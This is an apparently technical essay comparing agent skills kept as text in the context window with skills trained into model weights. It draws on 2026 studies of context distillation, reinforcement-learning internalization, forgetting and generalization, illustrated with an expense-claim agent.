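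After compaction, Claude Code keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of a skill. A 5,000-token expense skill would be kept in full, but an 8,000-token version would lose its last 3,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top. An agent that had used eight skills during the day, each at that limit, would get back only the five most recent.

Skills spread over several files are more likely to be partly lost from context. Claude Code rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, giving priority to those modified most recently. The agent reads forms.md without changing it, so more recently modified files would probably take its place. SKILL.md would return with its reference to forms.md, but the model would have to choose to open that file again.

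Compaction could do more harm to skills that the agent hasn't used yet. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, as of May 2026, states that Claude Code does not reinsert the list of skill descriptions after compaction. An agent that compacted its context before its first expense claim would have no description to match the claim against.

The harness applies these safeguards, so they don't depend on the model writing a good summary. *SKILL.state* (2026) goes further and removes the history altogether. At each step the model receives the unchanged skill text, a structured record of the current state, and the latest result. For the expense agent, the record might list the fields completed, the receipts outstanding and the approvals obtained. The skill is never far back in the context and is never compacted, but any detail missing from the record is lost. If the record has no field for the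 employee's remark that two guests shared the dinner, the model can't take it into account three steps later.

### Trained skills go wrong too

A skill in the weights avoids several of these problems, because a long history can't push it out and compaction can't delete it. For agents that run for days, this is a better reason to fine-tune than token cost.

However, training a model on new skills can make it lose earlier ones. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained models on one family of skills after another and found that performance on an earlier family could fall to zero within a few training steps on the next. At first, the model no longer matched requests to the earlier skill but could still perform it when told which skill to use. With further training, it lost the skill itself. A company that trained its model on expense claims in March and on supplier invoices in June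 could find that the model no longer handles claims.

Keeping each skill in its own frozen adapter prevents the overwriting. The paper's version sent 93.4 per cent of requests to the right adapter. The rest, about one in fifteen, went to the wrong one, which is the same kind of error as failing to open a written skill.

None of the studies discussed here runs a written skill and a trained version of it on the same tasks and counts the mistakes of each, as a fair comparison would. Li and colleagues and Tao and colleagues compare text with other text or with no text, Salle and colleagues count rules missing from summaries, and *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* compares ways of training. Their error rates come from different models and tasks, so they can't be meaningfully compared across studies.

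A company could run the comparison on its own claims, but it would need about 600 claims per version to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. SkillsBench has 261 runs per model and condition, from three attempts at each of 87 tasks.

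## Training a skill into the weights, compared with leaving it in the prompt

In 2026 several research groups trained skills into models and compared these models with ones that kept the skill's text in the prompt. Most of the trained models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. One of the two main training methods is context distillation, in which a model without the text learns to imitate a model that has it. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises the task with the text in its prompt while the training program gradually removes the text.

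### Imitating a model that has the file

Context distillation needs a teacher and a student, which can start as copies of the same model. For the expense skill, the teacher would read the skill file and the employee's request, and the student would see only the request. In the original method, the teacher writes the answers and training makes the student more likely to produce them. The student therefore gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. If it later puts a dinner in the hotel field, it has to continue from a form unlike any in the teacher's answers.

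Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the answers instead, which is what "on-policy" means. The teacher reads the skill file, the request and the student's answer, and computes the probabilities it would have given each possible token at every position. Training then minimizes

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

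Here x is the request, c the skill text, y the student's answer and y_<t the part of it before position t. The student is π_θ and the teacher π_T, and the expectation E averages over requests and over the answers the student writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical: KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the possible next tokens v. Only the teacher receives c, so the student can reduce the loss only by storing the effect of the text in its weights.

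Suppose the form has a field for whether a €45 taxi ride needs a receipt. The student gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3, while the teacher, which has the €40 rule in its context, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5, and training pushes the student toward "yes". Where the file makes no difference, as with the employee's name, the two models already give similar probabilities and the loss is close to zero. Training doesn't require correctly completed forms. The teacher's probabilities are the only target, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

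Ye and colleagues tested this with a model's notes on problems it had attempted, and with system prompts an optimizer had tuned for medical questions and for spotting harmful posts. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small grid puzzles. The teacher and student are the same size in every row of the table.

| Task and model | No text | Text in the prompt | Original distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
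| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Harmful posts, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The trained models did better than the same models reading the text, which imitation alone would not explain. Ye and colleagues point out that the trained models also saw training problems that the prompted models did not. On mathematics and the puzzles, the researchers saved a copy of the trained model every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which favors the trained models. The puzzle tests had only 128 boards, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, and choosing the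 best of 25 copies could account for much of the 5.5-point lead on Sokoban. I think these results are good evidence that training can match the text, but weak evidence that it can do better.

The training was short, at 50 steps of 128 examples each. It worked much better when the teacher's weights stayed fixed. Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9 per cent with a fixed teacher and 18.8 per cent when the teacher changed along with the student.

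### Practising with the text, then without it

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about 1.7, which makes it more likely, and each failure gets about −0.6, which makes it less likely.

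SKILL0, the method Lu and colleagues developed, builds on GRPO. At first the model practises with all its skill files in context. For ALFWorld, the simulated household, there are six short files. The one for heating tells the model to open the microwave, put the object in and then heat it. Training runs in stages, and the number of files allowed at stage s is

M_s = ⌈N (S − s) / (S − 1)⌉

where N is the number of files and S the number of stages. With six files and three stages, the budget goes from 6 to 3 to 0.

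A helpfulness test decides which files stay. Before training, the researchers sort a set of validation tasks into groups, one for each skill file. Every ten training steps, the model attempts each group with and without skill text, and the helpfulness of file k is the difference in accuracy:

Δ_k = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

The training program drops files whose Δ_k is zero or negative, ranks the rest and keeps as many as the budget allows. Suppose the expense skill were split into a file on currencies and one on approvals, and the currency file raised the model's accuracy on foreign claims from 88 to 90 per cent, while the approvals file raised its accuracy on large claims from 60 to 85 per cent. If the budget allowed only one file, the program would keep the approvals file.

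Helpfulness started low because the untrained model could barely use the files. It rose as the model learned to follow them, then fell back toward zero as the budget shrank. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 87.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks without any skill text, compared with 78.9 per cent for models that never saw the skills. When up to six files remained available throughout training, the model reached 85.9 per cent with the text but only 72.6 per cent without it, so it had learned to depend on the files.

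The result depends on the schedule, however. Withdrawing the skills more gradually, in five stages (6, 4, 2, 1, 0), gave only 71.1 per cent, worse than never showing the model a skill. Running the helpfulness test every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered the result to 78.1 per cent. A company training its own skills into a model this way would probably have to pay for several training runs to find a schedule that works.

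### SKILL0 against SkillRL

Lu and colleagues compared SKILL0 with SkillRL, which also uses reinforcement learning but still gives the model its skills at run time. Search-QA consists of seven question sets that the model answers using a search engine.

| Benchmark | Model size | GRPO, no skills | SkillRL, skills in the prompt | SKILL0, no skills at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3B | 79.9% | 82.4% | 87.9% |
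| ALFWorld | 7B | 81.8% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Search-QA | 3B | 36.4% | 38.9% | 40.8% |
| Search-QA | 7B | 41.9% | 47.1% | 44.4% |

SKILL0 outperforms SkillRL at 3 billion parameters, but the researchers compared it with a weakened reproduction that lacked the original's "cold start" and the evolution of its skill library. At 7 billion parameters, SKILL0 ties with SkillRL on ALFWorld and scores 2.7 points lower on Search-QA. On this evidence, training the skills into the weights causes little or no loss of accuracy, but doesn't reliably improve it.

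Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from the skills. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model with skill text in its prompt succeeded on 48.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without skills succeeded on 81.8 per cent, and adding skills raised that by 8 points, whether or not the skill text stayed in the prompt.

With 3-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld, SKILL0 also took in fewer tokens per step than SkillRL, about 380 compared with 2,210. Part of this saving comes from turning the agent's history into a picture, which the model's vision component encodes in fewer tokens than the text would need. AgentOCR, an earlier method that also turns the history into a picture but uses no skills, took in about 380 tokens too. GRPO, which keeps the history as text and uses no skills, took in 1,020. These figures suggest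 that leaving out the skill text saved roughly 1,200 tokens per step and using the picture saved roughly 640.

An agent could use the picture without having any skill trained into its weights. The other 1,200 tokens can be cached, and at Opus 5.5's price for cached reads they would cost about a fortieth of a cent per step.

### Skills the model writes for itself, and skills only the teacher sees

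In *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own skills. After some ordinary reinforcement learning, it summarizes its successful attempts as short strategies, which serve as the skills. It then attempts the same tasks with and without them, and the training program keeps the skills that raise the average reward. Finally, the model learns to take the actions from runs in which skills helped, but without the skill text in its prompt.

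The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from tests on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. All four versions of the agent started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.8% |
| Before internalization, skills in the prompt | 80.5% |
| Before internalization, skills removed | 71.9% |
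| After internalization, no skills in the prompt | 81.3% |

When the skills were removed from the prompt, the model lost everything it had gained from them. Training them into its weights restored that gain and put the model 0.8 points ahead of the prompted version, a difference of one task in the benchmark's usual set of 128.

*Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes SKALD, which adds distillation to GRPO. The teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes a skill card that states a principle, when to apply it and which mistakes to avoid. The student sees only the question. With GRPO alone, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because every attempt's reward then equals the group average. This was true of between 63 and 68 per cent of groups in the SKALD experiments. In those groups,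 the student can still learn from the teacher's probabilities.

On mathematics problems, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the average scores were:

- 45.52 for GRPO alone;
- 46.60 for GRPO with the skill cards in the prompt during training and removed for the test;
- 50.37 for SKALD.

No condition had the skill in the prompt at test time. The comparison therefore shows that the student internalizes a skill better when only the teacher gets the card than when the student gets it and it is later removed. It can't show that training a skill into the weights works better than leaving it in the prompt, although the title suggests this. The researchers limit their conclusion to models tested without the text.

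In a control experiment, the researchers assigned the skill cards at random, so the teacher usually had a card for a different problem. SKALD still scored 48.83, keeping about two thirds of its gain over GRPO. Matching the cards to the problems added only 1.5 points. An equally long GRPO run reached 46.31, so extra computing time doesn't account for the gain that remained with random cards. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training method rather than the content of the cards.

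How well distillation works depends on the quality of the text the teacher reads. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MDSKILL* that the skills an agent writes for itself often contain useless or wrong advice. In their WebShop experiment, the model learned more when its attempts without skills taught its skill-guided attempts than when the skill-guided attempts were the teacher, although both were better than no distillation. Their method therefore teaches from a skill-guided attempt only if that attempt succeeded and the skill-guided attempts succeeded more often than those without skills.

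The expense company would need a similar filter, because if its file gave the wrong date for currency conversion, training would copy the error into the weights.

### Advice from a stronger model

A company that wants to use a small model might have a large one write the skill file. Ye and colleagues tried this with notes on mathematics written by Qwen3-8B. The notes helped Qwen3-8B itself, but putting them in the prompts of 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models could lower those models' accuracy. Both small models improved when they were instead trained with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the notes only in the teacher's context.

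The form of the notes affected accuracy even for the model that produced them. Raw records of earlier problems and answers lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.1 to 70.5 per cent, while general lessons drawn from those records raised it to 77.4 per cent.

*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) successfully passes ability from a stronger model (the teacher) to a weaker one (the student) as text, without changing any weights. Both models attempt the same tasks. An analyst model, which never sees the correct answers, compares their records and writes up to three lessons per task about the student's mistakes and the habits both models share and should keep. Another agent merges the lessons into one SKILL.md, which the student reads from then on.

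| Benchmark | Teacher | Student | Student alone | Student with the skill | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet editing | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 69.7 | 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | GPT-5.6 Terra | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 73.1 | 78.5 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 56.2 |

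Across all the pairs Yuan and colleagues tried, the skill closed between 75 and 95 per cent of the gap between student and teacher. With the skill, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 8.3 times less per spreadsheet task than Terra. For the spreadsheet and household tasks, the researchers had given the teacher its own written skill to widen the gap, so part of what the student learned was probably the content of that skill, recovered from the teacher's behavior.

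The two experiments may disagree for several reasons. D-Skill's students are newer, and at least one is much larger than Qwen3-4B. Its lessons come from comparing the student's own attempts with the teacher's, whereas Ye and colleagues gave small models notes written for another model. The tasks also differ. The mathematics note "Modular arithmetic often reveals periodicity" gives a weak model little guidance on what to do next, while a spreadsheet lesson can name a step the student skipped. No experiment has separated these explanations.

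### What happens when the text comes back

A model trained to internalize a skill can perform worse when the skill's text is put back in the prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with on-policy context distillation, then restored the original text to the prompt. In 8 of the 14 combinations of task and model they tested, the text made the model worse, often causing it to get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text. In some of the others the text still helped, which suggests the model had not fully internalized the text.

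The training objective causes this. In the formula above, the student never has c in its prompt, so the loss depends only on how it behaves without the text. The same weights process the text when it is present, so training also changes how the student behaves with the text, which the loss doesn't constrain. In the paper's training curves, accuracy with the text eventually fell below accuracy without it.

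Lu and colleagues may have seen the same effect. When they put the skills back in the trained SKILL0 models' prompts, success on ALFWorld fell from 87.9 to 86.3 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model, and success on WebShop fell by 2.3 points at both model sizes. Each WebShop drop is three tasks out of 128, so any one of these drops alone could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues fix the problem by adding a second term to the loss:

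L = L_OPD + β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) )

L_OPD is the on-policy loss from before, and β, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the new term. The new term compares the student's distribution without the text to its distribution with the text. The training program treats the first as fixed, so the term moves the student's behavior with the text toward its behavior without it. This requires one extra pass through the model per training step. The new term reduced the share of correct answers that the text made wrong in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

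The effect matters most when the company changes a rule. If it has trained the expense skill into a model and then raises the receipt threshold from €40 to €50, it can put the new rule in the prompt as a quick fix until it can retrain the model. But the model has learned to work without the skill file, and its response to any version of that file is a side effect of training. It might apply €50 as instructed, keep applying €40, or start making mistakes on fields unrelated to the change.

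The extra loss term might even make this worse, because it rewards the model for giving the same answer with and without the text. A model trained this way could learn to ignore the file, including the edited line. I am inferring this from the objective, but a company could easily test it by changing one number in the file and seeing whether the answers change to match. A model that was never trained on the file has no older version in its weights to compete with the edited one.

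### Tasks outside the training set

Lu and colleagues trained their Search-QA models on questions from two of the seven sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested them on all seven. At 7 billion parameters, SKILL0 trailed SkillRL by about 3 points on both the two training sets and the five new ones, so skills in the weights transferred to new questions about as well as skills in the prompt.

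It is less clear whether the skills helped on new questions at all. At 7 billion parameters, SKILL0's whole advantage over AgentOCR, which had no skills, comes from one question set, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 66.9 per cent and AgentOCR 36.8. On the other six sets, they averaged 40.6 and 40.7. Bamboogle's questions require combining several facts, and one of the search skills is splitting a question into smaller ones, which might explain the gain. But two other unfamiliar sets also require combining facts, and there SKILL0 did no better than AgentOCR or only slightly better. Lu and colleagues cite Bamboogle as evidence of robust generalization, but I think one unfamiliar set out of five is too little for that.

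The researchers tested SKALD on five mathematics benchmarks that were not in its training data, and removed overlapping problems before training. The test problems were new but of a familiar kind. SKALD beat GRPO overall at all three model sizes, though not on every benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 52.8 on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, while GRPO scored 57.8.

Ye and colleagues checked for damage to unrelated abilities with IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. Scores fell by at most 0.6 points after on-policy distillation on mathematics or the puzzles. The original method lowered the Frozen Lake model's score by about 2 points. The small drops after on-policy distillation are reassuring if the model will also be used for other tasks, but IF-Eval doesn't measure whether the new skill generalizes.

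The hotel bill with breakfast included is a harder test. A trained model could have learned the purpose of the rules or only the answers to common cases, and it would score equally well on ordinary claims either way. Controlled studies of generalization deliberately vary the cases, so they are better evidence of which it learned than any of these benchmarks.

### From small models to frontier models

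All the comparisons between trained and prompted skills use models of at most 8 billion parameters. Models of that size gain a lot from training partly because they are poor at using text in the prompt. On ALFWorld, skills in the prompt raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from 31.3 to 48.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna, also untrained on the task, rose from 55.2 to 83.1 per cent with the skill from D-Skill. The two experiments used different skills and set-ups, but the difference is large enough to suggest that prompting can give newer models much of what older small models could gain only through training.

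The experiments show different trends with model size. SKILL0's lead over SkillRL on ALFWorld disappeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the 3-billion comparison used a weakened SkillRL. SKALD's lead over GRPO grew from 2.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.9 at 1.7 billion and 12.0 at 4 billion. The GRPO baseline never has the skill text at test time, so the growing lead doesn't show whether a larger model would still beat its own prompted version. Jiang, Xie and colleagues warn against inferring a scaling law from three sizes of one model family.

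A stronger model may still need training or instructions. He and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5.1 on WebShop without training them, and the models completed 16.5 and 12.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 81.3 per cent for the trained Qwen2.5-7B. On ALFWorld, Gemini 3 Flash reached 85.2 per cent, fairly close to SIRI's 93.0. WebShop probably has its own conventions that a model has to learn. The researchers didn't give the two larger models the skills, so the test doesn't show whether a page of text would have been enough.

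The tasks are also simpler than many of those that companies write skills for. ALFWorld has six types of household job, and its skill files consist of tips such as taking an object as soon as it comes into view. A frontier model hardly needs such tips in its prompt, let alone in its weights. It does need facts such as the company's €1,000 approval limit, which take up one line of the prompt.

Both training methods should work at any model size, since neither objective depends on the number of parameters. The gap in training that can make it harmful to put the text back in the prompt does not depend on size either, although how often the harm occurs could. These experiments do not show how much training would improve a frontier model over reading the file. For a small model, they support training where the text has failed, and the argument for using a cheaper model depends on training working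 in those cases.

D-Skill has the comparison closest to current models. Yuan and colleagues report that the written skill beat fine-tuning with one pass over the teacher's recorded attempts and performed about as well as fine-tuning with several passes. A well-written skill file can therefore compete with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper doesn't compare it with on-policy distillation or SKILL0, which are stronger training methods.

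## What models generalize from text in context and from fine-tuning

When the expense rules don't cover a claim, such as the hotel bill with breakfast, the model has to infer the answer. It can do this from a skill file in its context or from training on the same material, and it tends to get different questions wrong in each case.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Ben's mother is Anna" can complete the phrase "Ben's mother is" but may be unable to name Anna's son. A model that has the sentence in its context can usually do both. Berglund and colleagues, who first reported this failure of fine-tuned models, called it the reversal curse.

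*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the failure more exactly. Training presents a fact as A R B, where R is a relation, and the test gives the model B and the inverse relation R⁻¹ and asks for A. The test is valid only if the inverse follows from the fact. "Hotel bills are receipts" doesn't imply "receipts are hotel bills", so a model that doesn't infer the second from the first is correct.

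The failure arises when training on "Ben's mother is Anna" raises the probability of "Anna" after "Ben's mother is". This does not directly change the probability of "Ben" after "Anna's son is", because no training example has "Ben" in that position. When the sentence is in the context, both names come before the question, so the model can attend to either one.

Some training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that these methods can teach a model to answer reversed questions, but only if it has to predict the first name during training. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to fix the problem in ordinary left-to-right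 models by adding regularizing examples to the training data. Both approaches require a change to training before the model can answer reversed questions.

A very weak model can get a fact wrong even with the text in context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an in-context version of the reversal curse in GPT-2, a small early model, which can favor the wrong name even when the relevant sentence is in its prompt.

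### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the same documents in its prompt. The facts were invented, mostly with nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them earlier. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, without showing it the options.

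| Dataset | Material | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples linking names and descriptions | Naming a celebrity from the description, after examples that put the name first | Near ceiling in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Turning "femp are more dangerous than glon" round | Context ahead by a smaller margin |
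| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises | Drawing the conclusion | Context well ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
| Invented hierarchy | 2,200 short articles on 110 categories | Reversals, syllogisms and facts about held-out categories | Context moderately ahead, but hardly at all on held-out categories |

The celebrity test offers four names, so guessing would score 25 per cent, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero. Some training sentences had ended with other celebrities' names, and the model gave those names the highest probability whatever description came before them. If none of the wrong options had ended a training sentence, it might well have scored close to chance. The near-zero score therefore reflects both a failure to reverse the fact and a learned bias toward names that ended training sentences.

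The invented hierarchy is closer to a company's knowledge because its facts support each other. It copies real categories and renames everything. Gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals), and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), so gruds are rony. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can also infer the answer from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which links eagles to birds.

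The held-out categories are the most informative part for unfamiliar cases. The documents state only each category's parent, and the model has to infer the rest. In the expense skill, this would be like stating that e-scooter hire counts as local transport, then asking about its limit and its field on the form. Both methods struggled, and having the documents in context helped only minimally. The scoring gave the model no chance to reason before answering, so a current reasoning model might do better with the same text.

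The in-context model also worked with less material. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt (275 of 2,200 articles), partly because the documents repeated each other and partly because a longer context caused interference. Long contexts cause the same problem for agents. The in-context model's lead on text therefore depends on someone keeping the text short.

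Two further tests limit the result. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the in-context model did significantly worse, so its success depended partly on familiar kinds of words. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, putting the documents in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models, and several generations have followed.

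### Working out the consequences before training

Fine-tuning did much better once the researchers expanded the training data. They first had a model write rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. In a second version, the model had the whole dataset in its context and wrote out what followed from each document when combined with the others. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original documents plus these inferences. The fine-tuned model came close to the in-context model's near-ceiling score on the celebrity test and did better than the in-context model on many of the hierarchy tests.

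The weights can therefore hold a fact in both directions despite the reversal result, but only if training presents it in both. A model with the text in its context generates the inferences, so the reasoning happens once, before training, instead of at every call.

For the expense skill, the company could have a capable model read the rules and write a thousand consequences, such as "a €45 taxi ride needs a receipt". This would cost about $11 on Opus 5.5, with the 5,000-token skill cached and 500 tokens of output per call.

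The added material also helped in other experiments. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), models trained on a passage alone answered 33.5 per cent of questions about it correctly without access to it. Adding implications written by GPT-4.1 raised this to 46.3 per cent, and a much smaller model that had learned to write its own training material reached 47.0 per cent. The added material may not need to come from a strong model. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports no significant difference between paraphrases by GPT-4o and by Llama-2-7B.

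The layout of the training examples also matters. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from the expanded data when they split documents into single sentences. They think a model learns little from a sentence if the text before it already makes that sentence likely. *New News* (2025) reports that question-and-answer pairs written by the model itself were the best training material, but that putting a context in front of the training examples almost completely stopped the model from learning, an extreme case called contextual shadowing. A company that trains on completed claims with the skill file still in the prompt may therefore teach the model very little. SKILL0's model similarly came to depend on skill files that were never removed from its context.

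This remedy is limited for rare cases because a company can add only the consequences that it or its model thinks of in advance. If nobody writes an example about breakfast in the room rate, the trained model has to generalize to it without help. The researchers had already anticipated one of the inferences they would test, since their instructions for rewriting sentences included examples of reversals.

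### Learning a procedure from examples

A skill is a procedure, and it may not behave like a fact. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on this with an invented operation called a derivatoid, which changes a mathematical expression in roughly the way that taking a derivative does. The rules include:

- bˣ becomes xᵇ;
- c·xᵉ becomes (c + e)·xᵉ⁺²;
- sin(x) becomes meep(x);
- a product u·v becomes v·u + du·dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v.

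Under the rules, 35ˣ·sin(x) becomes sin(x)·35ˣ + x³⁵·meep(x). The model received worked examples without the rules, either in its prompt or as training data. The test used combinations missing from the examples. For instance, the examples might include exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, while the test used an exponential multiplied by a logarithm.

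With few examples, the in-context model did better, but its score hardly changed as examples were added, while the fine-tuned model's score kept rising. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of rules as on new examples of familiar combinations, so recombining the rules added little difficulty. This gives some reason to expect that a model could handle an expense claim that is both in a foreign currency and above €1,000, even if its examples show the two conditions only separately. However, the scores are based on ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for partly correct output, whereas a single wrong field makes an expense form wrong.

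Expanding the training data worked less well here than it had for facts. With eight examples, fine-tuning improved when each answer began by naming the type of problem ("This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function"). The gain disappeared when this sentence came after the answer, or when a language model rather than a program wrote the sentences. Lampinen and colleagues suspect the sentence helps mainly at run time, by making the model identify the problem before solving it. A trained expense model might also benefit from writing "meal, above €40" before filling in the field.

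A model that learns a procedure from problems written one way can also fail to apply it when they are written another way. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models the steps of a job and asked for the shortest time it could take. If chopping takes 10 minutes, boiling water takes 15, and cooking takes 20 once both are done, the answer is 35 minutes. The researchers wrote each problem in plain English, as a graph and as Python code, and trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one version at a time.

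Models trained on graphs or code did well on problems in the same form but not reliably on the English versions, although the method of solution was identical. Larger models showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning gave the best scores on the trained form, but its advantage shrank on the others. Training on English worked better, and a mixture in the right order worked best:

| Model and training | English problems | The same in African American Vernacular English |
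|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 80 steps on English | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on English | 78.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 steps on English, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | 78.2% | 72.4% |

The best trained model matched GPT-4o on ordinary English, but when the wording changed, its score fell 21 points and GPT-4o's fell 6. GPT-4o is much larger than the trained model and older than today's leading models, so the comparison shows only that a small trained model can look equal to a large general one until the input varies. A model trained on neatly filled-in expense requests could have the same trouble with a claim written as a hurried email.

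### Strings that follow a hidden grammar

Invented languages let researchers control exactly what counts as a new case. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used grammars that generate strings of symbols, in the simplest case digits. One symbol in such a grammar turns into "1 2 3" half the time and "3 1" the other half, and higher-level rules set the order of these blocks.

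The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each received up to 1,024 valid strings, either as training data or in its prompt, with no instructions. They measured each model's loss on new valid strings and on invalid strings that differed from a valid one by a single edit. The score, AUC, is the probability that a valid string gets a lower loss than an invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

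Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, typically with about 512 examples. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the most that some models could hold, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models, and the gap widened as examples were added. In three 7-billion-parameter models, including Qwen2.5-7B, in-context learning came close to fine-tuning.

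A longer window didn't close the gap. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B have windows of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers gave them as many as 1,536 examples (about 77,000 tokens), but their losses stopped falling and later rose. When they had to learn a routine from examples alone, most of the models in this study stopped improving before their windows were full. The exceptions were the Llama 2 and OPT families, whose short windows (about 4,000 and 2,000 tokens) filled up first.

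Both methods did equally well on changed languages, and both did well only on the one nearest to the original. That language differs from the original in one rule, which produces "1 3 2" instead of "1 2 3". The symbol that produces this block occurs five or eight times in each string, so about 98 per cent of the strings break the original grammar, and nothing in the examples shows that the rule has changed. The test therefore doesn't measure how well either method handles unfamiliar cases.

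This is like raising the expense agent's receipt threshold from €40 to €50, telling nobody, and marking the agent wrong for applying €40. An agent that had learned the old rules perfectly would fail. Low scores on the more distant languages are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would handle an odd claim under unchanged rules, such as the breakfast bill. They do show that neither method helps with a change that nobody announces. With a written skill, the finance officer can announce the change by editing the line.

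Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping material in context when the test language differs, because this leaves the model's weights, and so its general abilities, unchanged. The argument is reasonable, but in-context learning and fine-tuning tied in their tests on changed languages.

The choice of symbols also affected in-context learning, which did worst on tokens that were rare in the models' original training. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to rare tokens. This result and the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with nonsense names suggest that text in context works best when it uses ordinary words. A company whose skill depends on internal codes may do better to explain what each code means.

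### Older results in favor of fine-tuning

In 2023, the common view was that models generalize better from examples in context than from fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that earlier studies had compared very large models given examples in context with much smaller fine-tuned models. They tested both methods on the same OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples (16 in the main experiments).

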